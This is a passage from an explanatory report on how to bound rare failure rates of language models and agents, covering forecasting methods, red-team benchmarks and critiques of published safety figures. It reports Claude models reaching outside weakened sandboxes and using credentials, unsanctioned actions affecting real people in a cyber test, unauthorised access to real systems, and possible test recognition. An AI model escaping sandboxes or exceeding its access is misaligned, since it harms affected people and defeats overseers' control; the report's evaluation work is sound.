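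The formula also fails after a single death. The least favourable prior is then one in which good cars never cause a death, so the observed death rules them out and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the engineers also have to state a lower limit on the death rate.

The evidence for the prior must come from something other than the miles driven, such as design analysis, simulation or the record of a similar product. The result holds for any number of trials but, like any Bayesian result, is only as reliable as its prior. For language models, the obvious source of this evidence is the record of earlier versions, but a retrained model may not behave like them.

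### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain prompts that came close to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than the tester tried. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester draws perhaps 1,000 prompts from the distribution expected in deployment and measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can calculate the probability of one specific harmful reply even if it is one in a billion.
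2. The tester converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts in deployment, the tester extends the line to S = 1/n. The forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

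For example, suppose that the most dangerous 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, as the prompts become ten times rarer. On a straight line, each further tenfold step divides the exponent by 1.5 again, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

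Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast of the worst prompt | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
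|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which understates the risk because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

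The same forecasts can estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 500,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

The straight line in step 3 comes from an asymptotic theorem in extreme value theory. If the maximum of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. The theorem does not establish how far that is, or whether the top ten of 1,000 prompts have reached it.

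A forecast can therefore fail without warning. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 98% of the time, and the scores from that test may still lie on a perfect line. In the example above, the tester would forecast a worst case of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of those prompts contains the phrase.

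The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. The method is useful for deciding which behaviours need attention before release, but its forecasts are too low a third of the time, so they cannot replace an upper bound that is too low at most 5% of the time.

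### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Measuring the elicitation probability of a single prompt is expensive if the tester counts any harmful reply instead of one fixed sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They sample replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. For k replies x₁, …, x_k, the estimate is

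(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model, so each one counts as 1/5,000 of a reply. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate of the original model's rate is about 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. By comparison, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

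Angell and colleagues make the altered model by taking the average difference between the original's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then adding it to the model's activity as it generates text. This makes harmful replies more likely, but they may no longer resemble those the original would produce, which makes the importance weights vary widely. To limit the mismatch, they mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the prompts.

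Researchers tested five models on 313 harmful requests that contained no special attack. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Importance sampling matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The saving is far smaller than in the ideal case. The comparison with ordinary sampling is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference estimates came from only 10,000 samples per request. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful replies.

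The estimate is unbiased at every sample size, meaning that it is right on average over repeated tests, but that is not enough for a certificate. Suppose the original model can cause two kinds of harm and the altered model almost never causes the second. Most tests will then miss the second kind and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test will find it and give one that is far too high. The tester can guard against this by drawing half of 1,000 samples from the original model. If all 500 are harmless, however, the tester can only limit the rate of the second kind of harm to about 0.6%, the usual bound for 500 trials. Importance sampling can therefore greatly improve an estimate, but it does not give a better guaranteed upper bound unless the tester assumes that the altered model covers every important kind of failure.

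A low estimate for one prompt might also not apply to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They therefore used extreme value theory to combine estimates for many prompts and forecast the risk from new ones. This again requires the new prompts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

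Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study even rarer events in models with one, two or four layers. In each event, a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction, which happens with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At these rates, importance sampling over inputs often finds no example and estimates the probability as zero.

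Parulekar and Liu's alternative, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into stages. If one internal state in 100 reaches a first level, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those causes the event, the probability is one in a million, but the tester never has to estimate anything rarer than one in 100. They draw the internal states from a fitted distribution, so the estimate can be biased if the fit is poor. Their method did best in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted much more. A safety tester may reasonably prefer the older method for that reason, but its tendency to overestimate in experiments does not guarantee that it will always do so.

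### Adding up the possible outputs

For a single prompt, a tester can sometimes calculate the failure probability without sampling. The possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that reply. There are far too many paths to check them all, but a partial search still gives limits on the failure probability, and these need no confidence level because they don't depend on a random sample. For example, if the tester has found harmful replies with a total probability of 4% and safe ones with a total of 90%, the failure probability lies between 4% and 10%.

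*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates only a lower limit on a model's chance of giving a harmful reply. Its search favours branches that are probable and that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of known harmful replies. The limit holds even if this guide is unreliable, because the method counts only harmful replies that it has found. For a question about how to rob a bank, one search with a budget of 1,000 tokens showed that a Llama model's chance of a harmful reply was at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary sampling with the same budget gave a 95% interval of 0 to 10%. The search proves that the model can fail, but the only upper limit is the 10% from sampling.

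Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) introduced BEAVER, which calculates both limits. It always extends the most probable unfinished reply, and a fixed program labels each finished reply as acceptable or not. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search needs fewer model evaluations to resolve every sequence above a given probability.

BEAVER classifies a prompt as risky if the model's failure probability on it is above 10%, safe if it is at most 10%, and open if the bounds on that probability are too loose to tell. On 300 adversarial prompts designed to produce toxic text, BEAVER classified 281 as risky, 1 as safe and 18 as open for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-4B, it classified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. With the same maximum budget, a verifier that sampled replies at random proved far fewer prompts risky. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

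These replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation needed for the search grows quickly with length. The experiments also left up to 1% of the probability unexplored at each token, which is acceptable for a threshold of 10% but too coarse for one of 0.1%. The limits apply only to the tested weights and the model's unmodified token probabilities, and they depend on the program that labels the replies. Testers cannot use the method if they can access a model only through an interface that returns text.

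Wadhwa and colleagues extend the verdicts to a distribution of prompts by drawing prompts from it independently and applying the exact binomial bound to the number that BEAVER classifies as risky. For Gemma, 281 of 300 prompts were risky, so they can say with 95% confidence that at least about 90% of the distribution is risky. They count open prompts as not risky, so the lower bound remains valid even if some of those prompts are risky.

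For a safety certificate, the tester must count any prompt not proved safe as risky. For Qwen3-4B, that was 158 of the 300 prompts, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 58% on the risky share. BEAVER removes the uncertainty from sampling replies but not from sampling prompts. To certify with the same 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of prompts are risky, the tester still needs 2,995 independently drawn prompts, all proved safe. Even then, each safe prompt could have a failure probability of up to 10%, so certifying a low overall failure rate would require a much stricter definition of "safe".

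### Tasks that take several steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, require several steps. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use "clean sheet" for a result in which every attempt fails, and ask what it implies about an agent that can keep trying.

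Their example is a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Let pᵢ be the chance of passing milestone i in one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the tester can rule out any combination of chances that would produce forty failures less than one time in 40. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four chances are equal, at

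p = 1 − (1/40)^(1/40) = 8.8%.

The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

The risk from repeated attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails, where an attempt means one try at one milestone:

- If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.
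- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. With an 8.8% chance each time, the probability of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and more than 1% in 11. The same clean sheet then covers only 10 attempts.

An agent that can save files and notes will often keep some of its progress, so the limit of 10 is safer unless the environment erases the agent's work after each failure.

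Whether failures erase the agent's progress matters more as the number of attempts at milestones grows. To certify a completion risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, the tester needs about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if the agent keeps it. When successes are rare, the number of tests needed grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of attempts if failures erase all progress, with the square root if the agent keeps its progress only after the second milestone, and in direct proportion if it always keeps its progress. These growth rates are asymptotic, but the certificates hold for any number of attempts.

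All of them depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which the milestone tests do not check. The agent's chance of passing the next milestone in deployment must be no higher than its chance from the state the testers prepared, whatever has happened so far. An agent could break this assumption by learning from its failures or by reaching a milestone in a more favourable state than the prepared one. The model of the task also rules out skipped milestones and alternative routes.

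A shared cause of success can also break the assumption. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent adopts a strategy that passes every milestone, and that otherwise it fails them all. Each independent milestone test then has a 5% chance of success, and all forty tests fail 13% of the time. In that case, the tester would certify a completion risk of at most 1%, although the true risk is 5% per campaign.

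When every milestone trial fails, the upper bound on the agent's chance of completing the task is low almost entirely because the transport assumption permits multiplying the four milestone chances together. Forty failures on the complete task would only bound the chance of success at 8.8% per trial, and if the milestones can depend on one another in any way, forty milestone failures can't support a tighter bound. Testers can look for such dependence by also running the agent from start to finish, but when complete successes are very rare, they are unlikely to see enough of them to measure it.

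## Checking a published safety claim

Developers rarely publish safety results as certificates. They usually give a percentage, often beside the figure for an earlier model, and leave readers to work out what the test can support. A reader can go through the parts of a certificate in this order:

1. What did the testers count? Trying to leave a restricted environment and doing damage outside it are different events, and one can be many times as common as the other.
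2. How many independent trials did they run? A percentage without this number has no margin of error, and paraphrases or repeated runs add less than their number suggests.
3. What did they draw the trials from? The result applies to that population and to no other without a further assumption.
4. Who or what scored the trials? A judge that misses half of all failures halves the reported rate.
5. How did they choose the model and its settings, and when did they stop? If they tuned the system on the same trials, a fixed-test bound is too low.
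6. Which method gave the bound? If the testers published only counts, a reader can compute the exact bound from them.
7. Which settings will users get? A new system prompt or output filter can change the failure rate.

The order saves work, since there is no point in computing a bound before knowing what it would be a bound on.

### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Before release, it tested the model in a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) that testers had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

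The rate here depends heavily on which event is counted. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published two weeks after the release, describes Anthropic's test of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help to finish it. Anthropic distinguishes three events: reaching outside or trying to, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. The release figures of 3.1% and 39% are higher than the misuse rates, so if they come from Siren, they probably count the second event. Because the first event gives the highest rate and the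 third the lowest, a developer or a critic could pick whichever suits their case.

To judge the gaps between models, a reader needs the number of scenarios. Suppose that each model ran 1,000 independent ones. The standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is then

√(0.031 × 0.969 / 1,000 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 1,000) = 0.79 percentage points.

The gap of 0.2 points is a quarter of its standard error, and two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 80% of the time. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is 35.9 points, or about 22 standard errors. For Mythos 5.2, 31 failures in 1,000 scenarios give an exact 95% upper bound of about 4.2% on the failure rate.

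Neither conclusion depends much on the assumed 1,000. The small gap would reach significance at the 5% level only with about 60,000 independent scenarios per model. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 environments and more than 1,700 scenarios. If both models ran the same 1,700 scenarios once each, the gap amounts to three or four scenarios. A scenario-by-scenario comparison could be more sensitive, but the evidence is weak even in the best case for Mythos 5.2, where it failed only in scenarios that Opus 5.5 also failed. If two equally safe models had different results on four scenarios, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

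Clustering could weaken the larger comparison, because scenarios in the same environment share that environment's weakness. In the extreme case, all scenarios in an environment have the same outcome, so the test has only 26 independent trials. The rates of 39% and 3.1% then correspond to about 10 failures and 1 failure. If the two models were equally safe, the probability of a difference at least this large in that direction would be about 0.2% by Fisher's exact test, a finite-sample method for comparing two proportions. Mythos 5.2 is therefore clearly better than Mythos 5 on environments like these, but the data do not show a clear difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

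杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the models improved, though its researchers think that training on examples and environments with explicit boundaries may have helped. If those training environments resembled the test, the models may have improved less in other settings.

### From weakened sandboxes to deployment

The 3.1% does not estimate how often Mythos 5.2 will do this for users. Siren's scenarios are designed to be tempting, and real tasks seldom combine an insecure sandbox with something useful outside it. If one real task in 10,000 does, and the model behaves as it did in the test, such tasks would produce this behavior about 3 times per million real tasks, or about 310 times if the share is one in 100. The test does not measure that share. According to 杨, Anthropic also cautions that the results are not probabilities of harm in real use.

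The settings also differ, because Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards in its products. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Anthropic also tried *auto mode*, which checks commands before they run, and a tool for reporting weaknesses. With all three measures, the misuse rate fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

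If the 1,700 scenarios behind that 0% are independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.18%. If each of the 26 environments counts as one trial, the bound is 10.9%. Both bounds assume that Anthropic fixed the safeguards before testing, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it. Certifying the combined safeguards would therefore require new scenarios, preferably in new environments.

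A reader also has to check which product the test covered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A test of the bare model therefore describes neither product as customers use it. Treating the bare model's rate as an upper limit for both also assumes that safeguards can only lower the rate. A model could act differently when a filter blocks its first attempt, for example by looking for a way round it.

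Mythos 5.2 may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. cheema objects that Anthropic's wording doesn't even make clear how common such awareness was in audits of the model.

### Counting incidents

A reader can calculate a confidence interval from two published counts, as with AISI's July 2026 security test of Mythos 5. The challenge was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 10% to 36%. AISI had switched internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the interval describes that challenge under those settings. It does not apply to ordinary requests, or to AISI's present tests, in which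 internet access is no longer standard.

An incident count that comes from searching records depends on how the search was done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

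Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is too few to measure the search's sensitivity precisely. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four one time in twenty. So even if the four were a random sample of the serious incidents, the 95% lower bound on the search's sensitivity would be only 47%. Known incidents may also be easier to detect than the rest. The huge number of transcripts helps put an upper limit on how common *detectable* incidents are, but it provides much less evidence about incidents that the search cannot recognise.

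### The evidence in a clean red-team test

*Red-team* tests use prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Kaur measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Let p be the unsafe harm rate, and suppose that an acceptable model has half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

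[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench and an unsafe rate of 1%, the factor is 0.073, so a reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the unsafe rate a probability of about 7%. For an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

The result depends on comparing the unsafe model with one that fails half as often, but a more favourable comparison changes it little. A perfect model always passes, so the factor for that comparison is the chance that the unsafe model passes. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 59.4%, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 37%. This is the strongest evidence that 520 clean prompts can give against that failure rate, whatever acceptable rate is chosen.

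One harmful answer can raise or lower the odds of the unsafe rate, depending on what that rate is. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, a single harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds by 1.54, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean test. If the unsafe rate is 1%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.15, because an unsafe model would have given about five harmful answers. The clean result and the single failure are equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of about 0.13%. Kaur adds that a reproducible harmful answer also shows that the model can produce it. For a harm that must never occur, whether the model can produce it matters more than the rate.

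Kaur examined eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. The table shows what five of those sizes can establish, assuming independent prompts.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance that a 1% harm rate goes unseen | Chance that a 0.1% harm rate goes unseen | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
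| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to certify a rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to certify a rate below 0.1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, but argues that developers should stop using results with no failures to certify rates of harm too low for any feasible test to verify.

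Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. If a new model halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test with XSTest's 250 prompts has a 15% chance of detecting the improvement, and one with 2,100 prompts has a 59% chance. Reaching an 80% chance takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite that is long enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time can therefore be far too short to show that the model is twice as safe as its predecessor, even though the second claim is often the more prominent one in a release.

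These calculations concern only the number of prompts. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures how often a model gives harmful answers. Kaur also took the harm rates from published estimates instead of measuring them.

To check the population of prompts, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

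### Prompts, responses and campaigns

Even an exact count can be in the wrong unit. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The published figures aren't detailed enough to narrow this range.

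That disclosure is more useful than most. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none with the information about dependence needed to interpret such a rate. More recent documents do mention uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one difference from Claude Opus 5 as within the margin of error. To interpret such a statement, a reader still needs the number of independent trials and the method used to calculate the margin, especially if failures are so rare that a normal approximation is inaccurate.

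The unit matters most in adaptive red-teaming. An expert who sends 100 prompts and bases each on the last reply has run one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. That one trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much for the 0.1% rate above.

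If the same campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds that the model is unacceptable by only a third. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good. The testers also need a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour, to show that their method would have found it. They must then estimate how often the method succeeds against acceptable models, which Kaur considers harder. Developers rarely publish the method's success rate for either kind of model.

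### Claims that a capability is absent

Some safety claims are that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the ICML 2026 programme, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a statement that the model's success rate is below a threshold, and derive exact tests for it. Their sequential version, based on Wald's test, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For testing several capabilities at once, they offer the Bonferroni correction and the Simes correction. The Simes correction can be more powerful but is not valid under every kind of dependence.

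When they applied these tests to published data, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support their negative findings at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This is plausible, since ten failed attempts at a task leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate, which is too high to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The criticism is weaker because the thresholds are only implied. If a developer says only that a model cannot do something, the critic has to choose the threshold, and the same evaluation can have enough power for one threshold and far too little for another. A developer can prevent this dispute by stating the threshold before the test.

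An evaluator can also report that a test failed to give a bound. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model previously evaluated by METR had solved, and METR said it could not set the limit with these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on other evidence and did not present it as a measured bound. Even if the model had failed all 38 tasks, and the tasks were independent draws from a larger population, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate in that population would have been 7.6%.

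### Using a bound in a decision to deploy

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A statistical bound can support one part. Other parts have to show that the trials resemble deployment, that the scorer finds the failures, and that the system will be deployed with the settings that were tested.

Kaur gives a rule for how much evidence the statistical part needs. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. The decision-maker should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If L is 100 and the odds were even before the test, the test has to reduce them by a factor of 100. When Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that fails half as often, this takes 915 prompts without a failure if the unsafe model's failure rate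 is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The rule makes the value judgement in L explicit, but the answer also depends on prior odds that people may dispute.

A serious objection to all such figures is that a single number hides doubt about the assumptions. Suppose 1,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.3%, and reviewers are 95% confident that the assumptions linking the test to deployment are true. If those assumptions are false, the model might fail every time. Even if the 0.3% limit is certain to hold under the assumptions, the probability that the next use fails could be as high as

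0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.3%.

A million more clean trials would reduce this only to about 5.0%. The bound alone would give a very misleading impression of the total risk.

This objection is correct about a number reported on its own, but the bound is still useful. The objection is a reason for the reviewers to examine the assumptions instead of running more trials. They might also find evidence for a less extreme worst case. If that evidence limits the failure rate to 2% even when the assumptions are false, the total in the example falls to about 0.4%. When several assumptions are in doubt, the reviewers can add the probabilities that each is false. If four assumptions are true with probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 99%, the sum is 17%, so all four are true with probability at least 83%, however they depend on one another. These probabilities are judgements about particular facts. The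 confidence level of a test is a different kind of quantity, so multiplying the two would be a mistake.

Developers often express the whole argument in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, each with a weaker rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment.

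Four moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each piece would cut the odds of misalignment by two-thirds. Starting from even odds, four independent pieces would lower the probability of misalignment to about 1.2%. If all four relied on the same mistaken belief, for example that the company can recognise misalignment when it sees it, together they might lower the probability only as much as one piece would, to 25%. Verbal ratings such as "moderate" make this difference hard to see, because nobody can check how they combine.

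The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about how Anthropic decides whether a new model crosses a risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls these assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what test result would have counted as reaching it.

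A verbal risk rating can reflect new doubts about the assumptions behind a binomial bound. Anthropic changed its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents had increased its uncertainty. A bound computed from earlier trials would have stayed the same, even though there was now more reason to doubt its assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A good safety case can use both forms. It should state the bound and the conditions under which it holds, and include a separate judgement of how likely those conditions are to be true, expressed as probabilities where possible.

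Kaur suggests that reviewers could also calculate the most confidence each kind of evidence can contribute, then reject any safety case whose stated confidence exceeds the total. Kaur has worked this out only for tests of the kind above, and doubts that it will work for real safety cases, which mix statistics with qualitative arguments.

### Standards and regulation

Official guidance does not yet require most of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft describe its practices as voluntary. In a related document, NIST AI 800-3, NIST offers statistical methods to evaluators and buyers.

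International guidance leaves a similar gap. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, published a guide to good evaluation practice (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide excludes red-team tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, though for agents it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents. Most of the claims discussed above come from red-team or agent tests, and drawing a claim from a result requires interpretation.

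Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that laws and voluntary commitments, including the EU AI Act, increasingly require tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. This is weaker than requiring certification. Levy and Perl object that neither the Act nor NIST's risk framework gives a number for acceptable risk. Without such a threshold, nobody can say whether a test had enough trials.

Kaur proposes that developers register their thresholds and sampling plans before testing, that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret, and that outside evaluators judge whether a test's design can support the claim. Developers would also complete a standard form for each kind of harm, giving the unit of a trial, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within groups of prompts and an exact upper bound. The form also includes success rates against unsafe and acceptable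 models. Developers already have the counts and could easily publish them, but Kaur is too optimistic in saying that they have everything the form needs. They cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, and most would have to run new experiments to measure the success rates.
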